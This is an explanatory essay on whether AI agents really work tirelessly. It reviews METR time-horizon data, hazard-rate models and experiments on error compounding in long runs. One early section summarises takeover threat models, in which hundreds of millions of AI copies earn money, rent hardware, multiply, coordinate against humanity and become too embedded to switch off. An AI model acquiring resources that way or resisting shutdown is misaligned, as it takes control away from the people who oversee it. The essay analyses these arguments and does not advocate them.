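# Tireless AI Operation and the Decline of AI Agents over Long Tasks

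## What does it mean to say that AI never tires?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result and chooses again, until it stops or somebody stops it. Companies use agents for programming, research and office work, sometimes for many hours at a stretch. People who write about the dangers of AI have long listed tirelessness among its advantages over human workers, because software doesn't need sleep, weekends or holidays. Yet agents succeed less often as their tasks get longer, and in long runs they repeat mistakes and drift away from their plans. This can look like the fatigue of a person at the end of a shift. Whether the resemblance matters depends first on what "tireless" means.

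### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of this claim is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. Fatigue appears well after speed, in the fifth item, which also covers reliability, lifespan and sensors. "Brains become fatigued after a few hours of work", Bostrom writes, and after some decades they start to decay permanently, while microprocessors have neither limit. He lists this as a hardware advantage, separate from the software advantage of copying, which matters far more in later arguments about AI risk.

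Two years earlier, Sotala (2012) had argued more broadly in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that people suffer from procrastination, boredom, mental fatigue and burnout, and that a mind free of these "would have a clear advantage over humans". An artificial general intelligence might be designed without boredom. An upload, a human mind copied into software, would tire as its original did, so Sotala borrows two remedies from the researcher Carl Shulman. The operator could save a snapshot of the upload while it was rested and motivated, run it until it tired, then delete it and start again from the snapshot. Or the operator could edit the traces of fatigue out of its simulated brain. So even in this early literature, a digital mind could tire and still have an advantage, because it was easy to replace.

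Recent statements are vaguer about the mechanism. *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI development, describes human researchers at an invented company in June 2027 who work in shifts around the clock and burn themselves out trying to keep up, because "the AIs never sleep or rest". In the 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that takes on tasks lasting "hours, days, or weeks" and completes them on its own, as a smart employee would. Amodei does not use the word "tireless", but his description implies more than the line in *AI 2027* does, because a system can go without sleep and still do poor work in the second week.

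Other recent lists leave tirelessness out. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists six advantages of digital intelligence: speed of input and output, speed of internal processing, working memory, the ability to move between computers, lossless copying, and the sharing of experience between copies. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, names copying, speed, coordination and quick specialisation. The arithmetic of the argument may explain why these lists omit tirelessness.

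### The argument it belongs to

Much writing on AI catastrophe imagines a machine far cleverer than any person. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, sets that assumption aside. Suppose AI systems have only the abilities of a capable person working remotely from a computer. They could still come to outnumber and out-resource humanity, Karnofsky argues, and if they coordinated against it they could win. The numbers come from an estimate of computing costs. Training the first such system takes about 10<sup>30</sup> operations and running one copy takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so the computing power that went into training would pay for

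10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of running time,

or roughly 300 million years. That is several hundred million copies for about a year each, which Karnofsky compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and multiply.

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes the same route, which it calls an army of AI copies. There, people come to depend on the copies so heavily that switching them off would wreck the economy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the weaker claim that systems worse than humans in some domains can still be hard to control if they run at sufficient scale or are involved in consequential decisions. But it stresses that inadequate control is far from extinction, and that the steps between them need separate arguments.

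What all this needs from a list of advantages is power. The philosopher John Danaher made the point in a 2013 commentary on Sotala's paper for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI with hostile goals and no more means than a hostile person is no more alarming than the hostile people we already have. The doomsday argument therefore leans on a premise that AI would be vastly more powerful than us, and Danaher thought Sotala's advantages supported that premise without quite securing it, since they would also have to be advantages of the right kind. The army of copies is one answer. It gets a large power out of ordinary ability by multiplying:

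gross work per week = number of copies × speed relative to a person × hours worked.

Tirelessness is the last factor. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works about 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 times as long. Holidays and sick leave reduce a person's working year to about 1,800 of its 8,760 hours, which raises the ratio to about 4.9. Both ratios are gross figures, calculated as if the last hour of work were as good as the first.

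The factor of four or five gained by running all week is small compared with the gains from speed and copying. Amodei expects AI systems to act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and in millions of copies. One copy running all week does 42 times a person's weekly work at ten times human speed, and 420 times at a hundred. Human organisations can also cover every hour of the week by hiring more people, and many do. A hospital, for example, keeps one post filled day and night by hiring four or five people to share it.

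The factor is also easy to count twice. Karnofsky's 300 million copies run every second of the year, so a head count understates their labour relative to that of human workers. The copies equal 6% of five billion people, but they would work about 29% as many hours as five billion people each working a full 1,800 hours a year. That conversion is fair, but it would be a mistake to start from a stock of computing power and then add a bonus for round-the-clock work. If each copy rested for sixteen hours a day, its owner could run other copies on the idle chips, so the total hours worked depend on the hardware, and rest affects only which copies work them.

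Where tirelessness does something that copying cannot is in work that has to happen in order. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a program runs on many processors. If a fraction *f* of the work can be split up, then *n* processors give a speedup of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

The formula holds for workers too. Suppose nine-tenths of a 4,000-hour project can be shared out. A thousand copies finish that part in 3.6 hours, but the other 400 hours form a chain in which each piece depends on the one before, so the speedup is only about 9.9. The resulting 404 hours of work take about ten weeks at 40 hours a week, or a little under two weeks and three days around the clock. Sotala adds a qualification from the computer scientist John Gustafson that the part that can be split tends to grow with the size of the problem, so extra processors often make a bigger job possible even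 if they don't make it quicker. Still, any plan that unfolds over months, such as gradually gathering money, servers and human allies in the catastrophe scenarios, contains long chains. It needs either an agent that can stay on one job for a long time or a good way of handing the job on.

### An agent at work

To see how an agent stays on a job, suppose an online shop charges the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes, and a programmer gives the bug to an agent. The agent's language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot access the shop's code by itself. The software around the model, called the scaffold, does that. It also gives the model tools, stores its notes and selects the text it receives at each step.

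The scaffold first sends the model the programmer's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command to search the code for the word "discount". The scaffold runs the search, adds the command and its result to a record, and sends the record back to the model. This exchange is one step. In the next step the model opens a file. In later steps it runs the shop's tests, edits a line, and runs the tests again, and a different test fails. After twelve steps the tests pass and the model reports that the bug is gone. The whole attempt, from request to report, is a run.

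A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, or pieces of words. Suppose the request and the tool list take up 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,500. The twelve-step run then ends with 20,000 tokens in the record. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, the same agent could run for 132 steps before filling it. After that, the scaffold has to cut something. It can replace the earlier part of the record with a summary, which engineers call compaction, or hand the job to a fresh instance, a new copy of the same model that starts with an empty or rebuilt context.

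Only the record and the state of the shop's code carry over between steps. The same model produces step one and step twelve, but its input is longer at step twelve.

### Three claims in one word

"Tireless" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One meaning is that the hardware keeps running. Bostrom makes this claim, and it is largely true, although chips do fail and data centres do lose power. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation METR publishes its measurements of AI agents, reports that a round of about a thousand test runs should in theory take around a day but often needs restarts because the infrastructure breaks. Such breakdowns inconvenience the operator but don't change the model. As Genewein and colleagues point out, an operator can halt a digital system, back it up, move it to another computer and resume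 it where it left off.

Another meaning is that use does not wear the model down. Training fixes a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers it consists of, and ordinary use does not change them. A copy that starts on a bug this morning has the same weights as one that started on a bug a month and a million runs ago, and no amount of work in between makes it slower or more careless. In 2010, Shulman speculated about starting uploads from a rested snapshot, which is how language models normally run. The claim would need revising for a system that kept learning from its own work. *AI 2027* describes a scenario with such a system in near-continuous training. Its weights would change over a month, which could make it better or worse.

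The remaining claim is that the quality of work holds up during a run. The other two don't imply this, because steady chips and unchanged weights guarantee only that the model stays the same, while its input changes at every step. By step 130 of the discount bug, the model is working from a record of nearly 200,000 tokens, including old search results, abandoned ideas and perhaps an uncorrected wrong guess from step nine. If the work gets worse, the cause must be that record, the shop's increasingly tangled code, or the difficulty of what remains to do.

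Measurements of agents call only this last claim into question. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that AI systems could not yet reliably do most work that takes days or longer, in the same article that listed the advantages of AI workers. Agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could then. Even if the statement was accurate, it doesn't show that the agents got worse during a task. Long tasks may just be harder, or they may give agents more chances to fail at a constant rate.

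An agent can also work around the clock without testing the claim about quality. If it answers customers' questions day and night, it may start a new run for each customer, and no run needs to last more than a few minutes. METR makes the same distinction when it defines its tasks. It counts solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or a thousand copies of an agent could divide up the problems. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Steady hardware and fixed weights are enough to keep an agent doing the first kind of job 168 hours a week, but the second kind also requires the agent to keep working well throughout a single long task.

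### Ten hours of what?

Reports of how long agents can work mix up three measures of length.

The most widely quoted measure of a task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes the horizon for 80% success, which is shorter. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and METR thinks they probably overstate the time an expert who knew the code would need.

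A ten-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that the agent runs for ten hours, much less that it works well for ten hours and then tires. METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate thus depends heavily on which task it was given. A worker who tired after about two hours would fail more evenly across tasks of that length.

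Clock time is how long the run lasts. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code quickly and partly because they take fewer actions, often writing a piece of code in one attempt and looking up less. It gives no exact times, since these vary with the company that serves the model and with the set-up. If "several" means five, a successful run on a task that takes a person ten hours lasts two hours. An agent that waits all night for a slow simulation also has a long run, though it may have done very little.

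The number of steps is a third measure, and it is usually the most useful for finding a decline within a run, because each step adds to the record and gives the agent a chance to go wrong. Human hours don't convert into steps at a fixed rate. *On Economics of ASI Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that models what agents cost to run, assumes 50 to 120 steps for each hour of human work, depending on the task's complexity. On that assumption, a ten-hour task takes 500 to 1,200 steps. If the run lasts two hours, the agent takes a step every 6 to 14 seconds. If each step adds 1,500 tokens, as in the example of the discount bug, the record grows to between 750,000 and 1.8 million tokens, enough to fill a 200,000-token context window about four to nine times.

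## How far does an agent get when small errors compound?

An agent that never tires can still fail at long tasks, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, from the first to the last. It would fix the online shop's discount bug, a job of twelve steps, in 89% of its runs. It would complete a job of 132 steps, enough to fill its context window, without a mistake in 27% of its runs, and a job of a thousand steps in about one run out of 23,000.

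### One step after another

Write *p* for the chance of getting one step right. If the job needs every step to be right, the chance of getting through *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

success after *n* steps = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

To find the length at which success falls to some level *s*, set *p*<sup>*n*</sup> equal to *s* and take logarithms. That gives *n* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and so

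horizon at success rate *s* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*).

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% horizon of about 69 steps. At 99.9% the horizon is about 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is about 6,931. Each extra nine multiplies the horizon by about ten. This is because ln(*p*) is almost exactly minus the error rate when the error rate is small, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate.

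*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy on single steps doubles its horizon, from 69 steps to 138. Each further doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy. A horizon of one step requires 50% accuracy, two steps 71%, four 84%, eight 92% and sixteen 96%. The length of task that agents can finish could therefore grow exponentially while their accuracy on single steps rose slowly towards 100%.

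Long tasks leave very little room for error. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours of human work. At 50 to 120 steps per human hour, a 27-hour task takes 1,350 to 3,240 steps. If the formula held, an agent that finished half of such tasks would make a fatal error only once every 1,900 to 4,700 steps.

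The formula assumes that each step's outcome is independent of the others, that accuracy stays constant, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions explicitly and adopt them only for illustration. In their own experiments, accuracy did not stay constant.

Repairing errors can greatly extend the horizon. When the agent's edit to the shop's code broke a test, it saw the failure and fixed it. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten of those errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. The curve keeps its shape as long as the agent keeps fixing the same share of errors, so *p* is best read as the chance that a step introduces no error that remains at the end of the task.

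Dependence between steps can matter even more. An agent might get every step right in 99 runs out of 100, then misread the request in the remaining run and get every step wrong. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, and it completes 99% of hundred-step jobs, while the formula predicts 37%. The formula describes errors scattered at random through a run, but an agent that lacks a skill the job requires is likely to get stuck at the same place however often it tries.

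In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested how success falls as jobs get longer, using nine fairly old models and artificial jobs of 2 to 32 dependent steps, such as keeping track of several account balances. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and job, *p*<sup>*n*</sup> fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. In the other eight, success held up and then collapsed. When the open model Qwen2.5-72B had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, it succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. If its accuracy per link had been the same with sixteen links as with eight, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time.

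### An agent's half-life

Nobody knows in advance how many steps most real tasks contain. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length in the minutes a person would need instead of in steps. The data covered 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon.

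Toby Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of work, given no failure so far. Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard rate too, which is why physicists can give each kind a half-life. An agent's half-life would be its 50% horizon, *T*:

success on a task of length *t* = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

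This is *p*<sup>*n*</sup> again, with human minutes in place of steps. Dividing the task differently doesn't change the total risk, so six ten-minute pieces together carry the same risk as one sixty-minute piece.

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work simply by doing a day's work twice. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also implies that an agent five hours into a task is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just begun, as would be true of a worker who could neither tire nor learn on the job.

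Ord found that the half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. It also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that led METR's ranking at the time, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

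People fit the constant-hazard model less well. In METR's data they succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would leave them with about 6% success at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord also suggested that the difference could arise because METR pooled people of different ability, and the average of several half-life curves always falls more slowly than a single one.

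### When the hazard changes

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. The reason was an analysis that Gus Hamilton had published the month before, which fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients last. It adds one number, the shape parameter *k*:

success on a task of length *t* = 2<sup>−(*t*/*T*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>.

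With *k* = 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rises as the work goes on if *k* is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if *k* is below 1, so a run becomes safer once it has survived its early stages. At *k* = 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the task length doubles.

Hamilton's estimate of *k* was below 1 for every model. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6, and Hamilton's range for the strongest models was 0.6 to 0.9. For people it was about 0.37. With 50% success at an hour and a half, that value gives 22% at twelve hours, the figure that had puzzled Ord. Ord was persuaded because *k* came out significantly below 1 for one model after another. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

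Values of *k* changed little as models improved. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower at every length. This agrees with Ord's earlier observation that the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's trend had doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. Horizons at all success rates can only grow by the same factor if the hazard falls by that factor throughout. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, to be an exception because it had a long 50% horizon and an unremarkable 80% horizon, which is what a human-like *k* would produce. But its estimated *k* was similar to that of other agents, and Ord could not explain why.

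Taken at face value, these results are the opposite of fatigue. A tiring agent should have a *k* above 1.

### Reading a 27-hour horizon

The value of *k* greatly affects what an agent is good for, even when the 50% horizon stays the same. The table applies the Weibull formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last column uses the human value of *k*.

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
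|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 84 seconds | 1 second |
| 90% horizon | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 76 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Success on a 108-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower *k* raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. At four times the horizon, an agent with *k* = 0.6 succeeds about three times as often as one with a constant hazard. But if the required success rate is 99%, the agent with *k* = 0.6 can handle tasks of only up to a minute and a half, while the constant-hazard agent can handle tasks of up to 23 minutes.

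Nobody should take the 84 seconds literally, still less the one second. METR's earlier suite has about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than twenty hours, so there are few at any given length, and failures that happen once in a hundred runs are hard to count. The 99% horizons come from extending a curve that mostly reflects what happens near 50%. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, has the form

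success on a task of length *t* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*T*)<sup>β</sup>),

where β sets how steeply success falls. With β = 1 and a 27-hour horizon, the 80% horizon is 6.75 hours and the 99% horizon is 16 minutes. According to Ord, Hamilton found that this curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull overall, although its 99% horizons were about twenty times as long. Ord still leaned slightly towards the Weibull as the more plausible of the two, and called horizons at 99% reliability deeply uncertain.

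Other comparisons have not settled the matter. In March 2026, METR published a research note by Alexander Barry that tested how well about a dozen ways of drawing the curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A log-logistic with the same steepness for every model did best, and the Weibull did about as well as most of the rest. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential and logistic curves ranked the models in much the same order on a set of mathematical programming problems and gave similar horizons.

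Barry's note also identifies a weakness in the short-task data, where agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The log-logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so fitting them flattens the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. When Barry changed its results to perfect success on every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. A low *k* also corresponds to a flat curve, so some of the apparent fall in the hazard may come from blunders that can spoil a run of any length, rather than from how agents behave several hours in.

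The 27 hours is also uncertain because it depends on how long people take. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR's horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's. Work inside companies may also be harder for agents than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI with horizons estimated for the same models from benchmark scores and METR's measurements. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon at Google.

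### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Even if the pooled hazard falls, the agent may not become steadier as it works. Suppose a test consists of a thousand runs on easy tasks, where the agent has a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and a thousand runs on hard tasks, where it has a constant hazard of 1.0 per hour.

At the start, the pooled hazard is 0.55 per hour. After two hours, 819 of the easy runs are still going but only 135 of the hard ones, so easy runs make up 86% of the survivors and the pooled hazard has dropped to 0.23. After five hours, 607 easy runs and 7 hard ones remain, and the pooled hazard is 0.11. It falls because most of the hard runs have failed and no longer count toward the average, even though neither kind of run has become safer.

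METR compares tasks of different lengths rather than tracking when runs fail hour by hour, but the effect is the same. If each length has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds at 48% of two-hour tasks and 31% of five-hour tasks. A constant hazard fitted to the two-hour figure would predict 16% at five hours. A Weibull curve drawn through the two success rates has a *k* of about 0.5, lower than the typical value for agents, even though every hazard in the example is constant.

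Ord described this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves how general it is. Every Weibull curve with *k* of 1 or less, and every log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, can arise from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The fitted *k* therefore only sets a minimum for the *k* within tasks. If the pooled curve has a *k* of 0.6, the hazard within each task may be falling, constant or even rising, provided that the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Measuring the same curve more precisely would not show which. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant hazards, the Weibull fit returned a *k* of 0.53.

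The same explanation may apply to people. The human *k* of 0.37 comes from data pooled across both people and tasks, and each kind of pooling can make the hazard appear to fall.

The table is still useful for a task picked at random from a mixture like METR's, because its figures depend only on the pooled curve. But the curve doesn't show why the hazard falls, so an employer who sees an agent still working well after five hours can't tell from it whether the agent gets more reliable as it works or the task was one of the easier ones.

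Tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of 228 METR tasks was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. For tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose with time. They also counted how often repeated runs of one model on one task all ended the same way. Zhao reports that this happened in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Agents tend to succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others, and the half-life model can account for this only if each task has its own half-life.

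Variation in task difficulty also affects what "80% reliable" means. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for their length will do worse on random tasks of that length, because an easier task can raise its success rate by at most 20 percentage points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that the 80% horizons for average and random tasks differ by about a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and less than one minute for random tasks. Members of METR's staff replied that METR's curve already includes runs on tasks of every difficulty, so its 80% horizons are much closer to the figure for random tasks. Moss conceded that the post had misdescribed METR's method. Barry built a similar model and got 80% horizons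 about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were far shorter than METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans as real differences in difficulty.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task can test whether an agent's hazard on that task is constant, which the pooled curve can't show. If it is constant, the chance that two runs of a two-hour version both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a four-hour version succeeds, because the total risk is the same. This also holds for a mixture of tasks. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both chances are 34%.

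If the hazard rises during a task, the two short runs should do better than the long one, because both cover only the safer early part. If the hazard falls, they should do worse.

Zhao made this comparison with METR's published runs. No model gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. For five of the strongest models in METR's older data, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the results suggested a rising one. METR's newer data were less consistent. When Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times, to exclude shared technical faults, three of the five models that could be tested still showed a rising hazard. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks that people had been timed completing, leaving out those whose length METR had estimated, the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten of the strongest models.

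So the evidence that convinced Ord is weaker than it looked, and the evidence for the opposite view depends on which tasks go into the analysis. Even a clearly rising hazard would have two possible explanations. Agents might make more errors as a run goes on, or a task that takes a person twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an agent from the first step, for instance because more parts must fit together. METR's data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they include each task at only one length. Distinguishing them would require experiments that give an agent the same job at several lengths or score every step.

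## Do agents make more errors per step as a run goes on?

To check whether an agent gets worse during a run or the task just gets harder, researchers can give the agent the same small operation many times and mark every answer. If the hundredth operation is no harder than the first, any fall in accuracy must come from what the agent has read or done in between. Since 2025, several researchers have run similar experiments, mostly on small or already old models. Accuracy usually fell, but some of the fall came from earlier mistakes left in the record of the run, and accuracy on some kinds of operation stayed steady for hundreds of steps.

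### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task with steps so simple that a model fails only because there are many of them. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it is given a word and has to look up the word's number, add it to the running total and report the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −30, the total is 12 after "apple" and −18 after "grape". The model doesn't need to plan, because the instructions for each turn are given, and it doesn't need outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in its context.

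One mistake makes every later total wrong, so counting wrong totals would show a decline even if the model's skill never changed. Sinha and colleagues instead counted a turn as correct if the new total equaled the model's own previous total plus the right number, even if that previous total was wrong.

The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which were told to answer immediately without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. Larger models lasted longer before their first mistake.

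### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

By turn 100, the model's context is longer and contains the model's own wrong answers. To separate these two possible causes of falling accuracy, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any drop in accuracy since the first turn had to come from length. Raising the share of wrong answers left the length unchanged, so any further drop had to come from the errors.

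Both causes reduced accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues named self-conditioning. Comparing results at a fixed turn also controls for a small flaw in the task. Totals drift away from zero, so by turn 100 the model is typically adding to a three-digit number, which is slightly harder than adding to a two-digit one.

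Self-conditioning also affected larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so models of this size could largely handle a context of that length. But their accuracy dropped as the errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text, and the likely continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including patterns of errors.

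Self-conditioning can make an agent anything from slightly worse to wrong most of the time, depending on how strong the feedback is. Suppose a model errs in 2% of turns when its record is clean, and each percentage point of errors in the record adds half a point to that rate. The error rate then settles at 2% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4%. If each point adds 0.9 points instead, the rate settles at 20%.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work, using failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like it was present in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores). This evidence is much weaker, because nobody edited these histories to test what caused the failures. An agent that repeats a failed search may be copying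 its earlier steps, or it may not know a better search.

### Thinking before each answer

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models when Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking, a mode in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers train this mode with reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the task right rather than continuing the text plausibly. With thinking on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the wrong answers did not lower accuracy.

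Simpler remedies worked less well. Models without such training still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step. An instruction to recheck the previous total helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the added text made them run out of context sooner. The instruction barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Qwen3 was the only family of thinking models in the experiment, so the result may not extend to all of them. It also may not extend to tasks where an agent has to use its earlier answers. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), reasoning models with wrong draft solutions in their context made structurally similar errors, even when given explicit signals that the drafts were wrong. Training against the effect and cleaning up the context each helped, but neither restored the accuracy the models had without drafts. Both findings can be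 right, because a draft of the current problem is more likely to mislead a model than an old sum is.

An agent can also need its earlier reasoning. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length fingerprint. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in order and copy four long numbers from each call to the next. On one company's servers, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those were correct. If errors were independent, that success rate would require about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint, some because the researchers aborted them during development.

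When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its record, its success rate collapsed. Putting the same words back in the visible part of its replies did not help, and the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from keeping earlier reasoning, which improved Qwen3 models' scores on multi-turn tool use by about 2–5%.

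The failures in the MD5 experiment don't look like the result of exhaustion. Nearly half of the 71 unfinished runs stopped within the first 24 calls. Several of the longer runs skipped the same rounds, 40 to 47 of the procedure's 64. This repetition suggests that the model has trouble with that part of the procedure, since we would expect a tired worker to slip at different places on different days.

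### How much fits in one reply

Thinking also greatly increased how much work a model could do in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long list of words at once and found the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3, which answered without thinking, managed at most six, while its thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's figure would mean about one mistake in 9,750 steps. These were the records as of September 2025, and nobody appears to have published newer ones for this task.

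Such records show how much a model can do before it fails, but not whether it gets worse along the way. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering that question in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-5, Grok 4 and three other models to repeat one operation many times in a single reply, for instance replacing each letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The success rate stayed nearly perfect for short strings and then dropped sharply, at lengths from 7 to 344 depending on the model and the task. A constant error rate, which would make success follow the *p*<sup>*n*</sup> curve, did not fit any of the 19 curves measured.

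This is stronger evidence that errors are not independent than that accuracy declines late in a task. Hou and colleagues compared long strings with short ones, not the end of a string with its beginning. A model may handle a long string less accurately from the first letter, as a person who sees that a list is long might skim it from the start.

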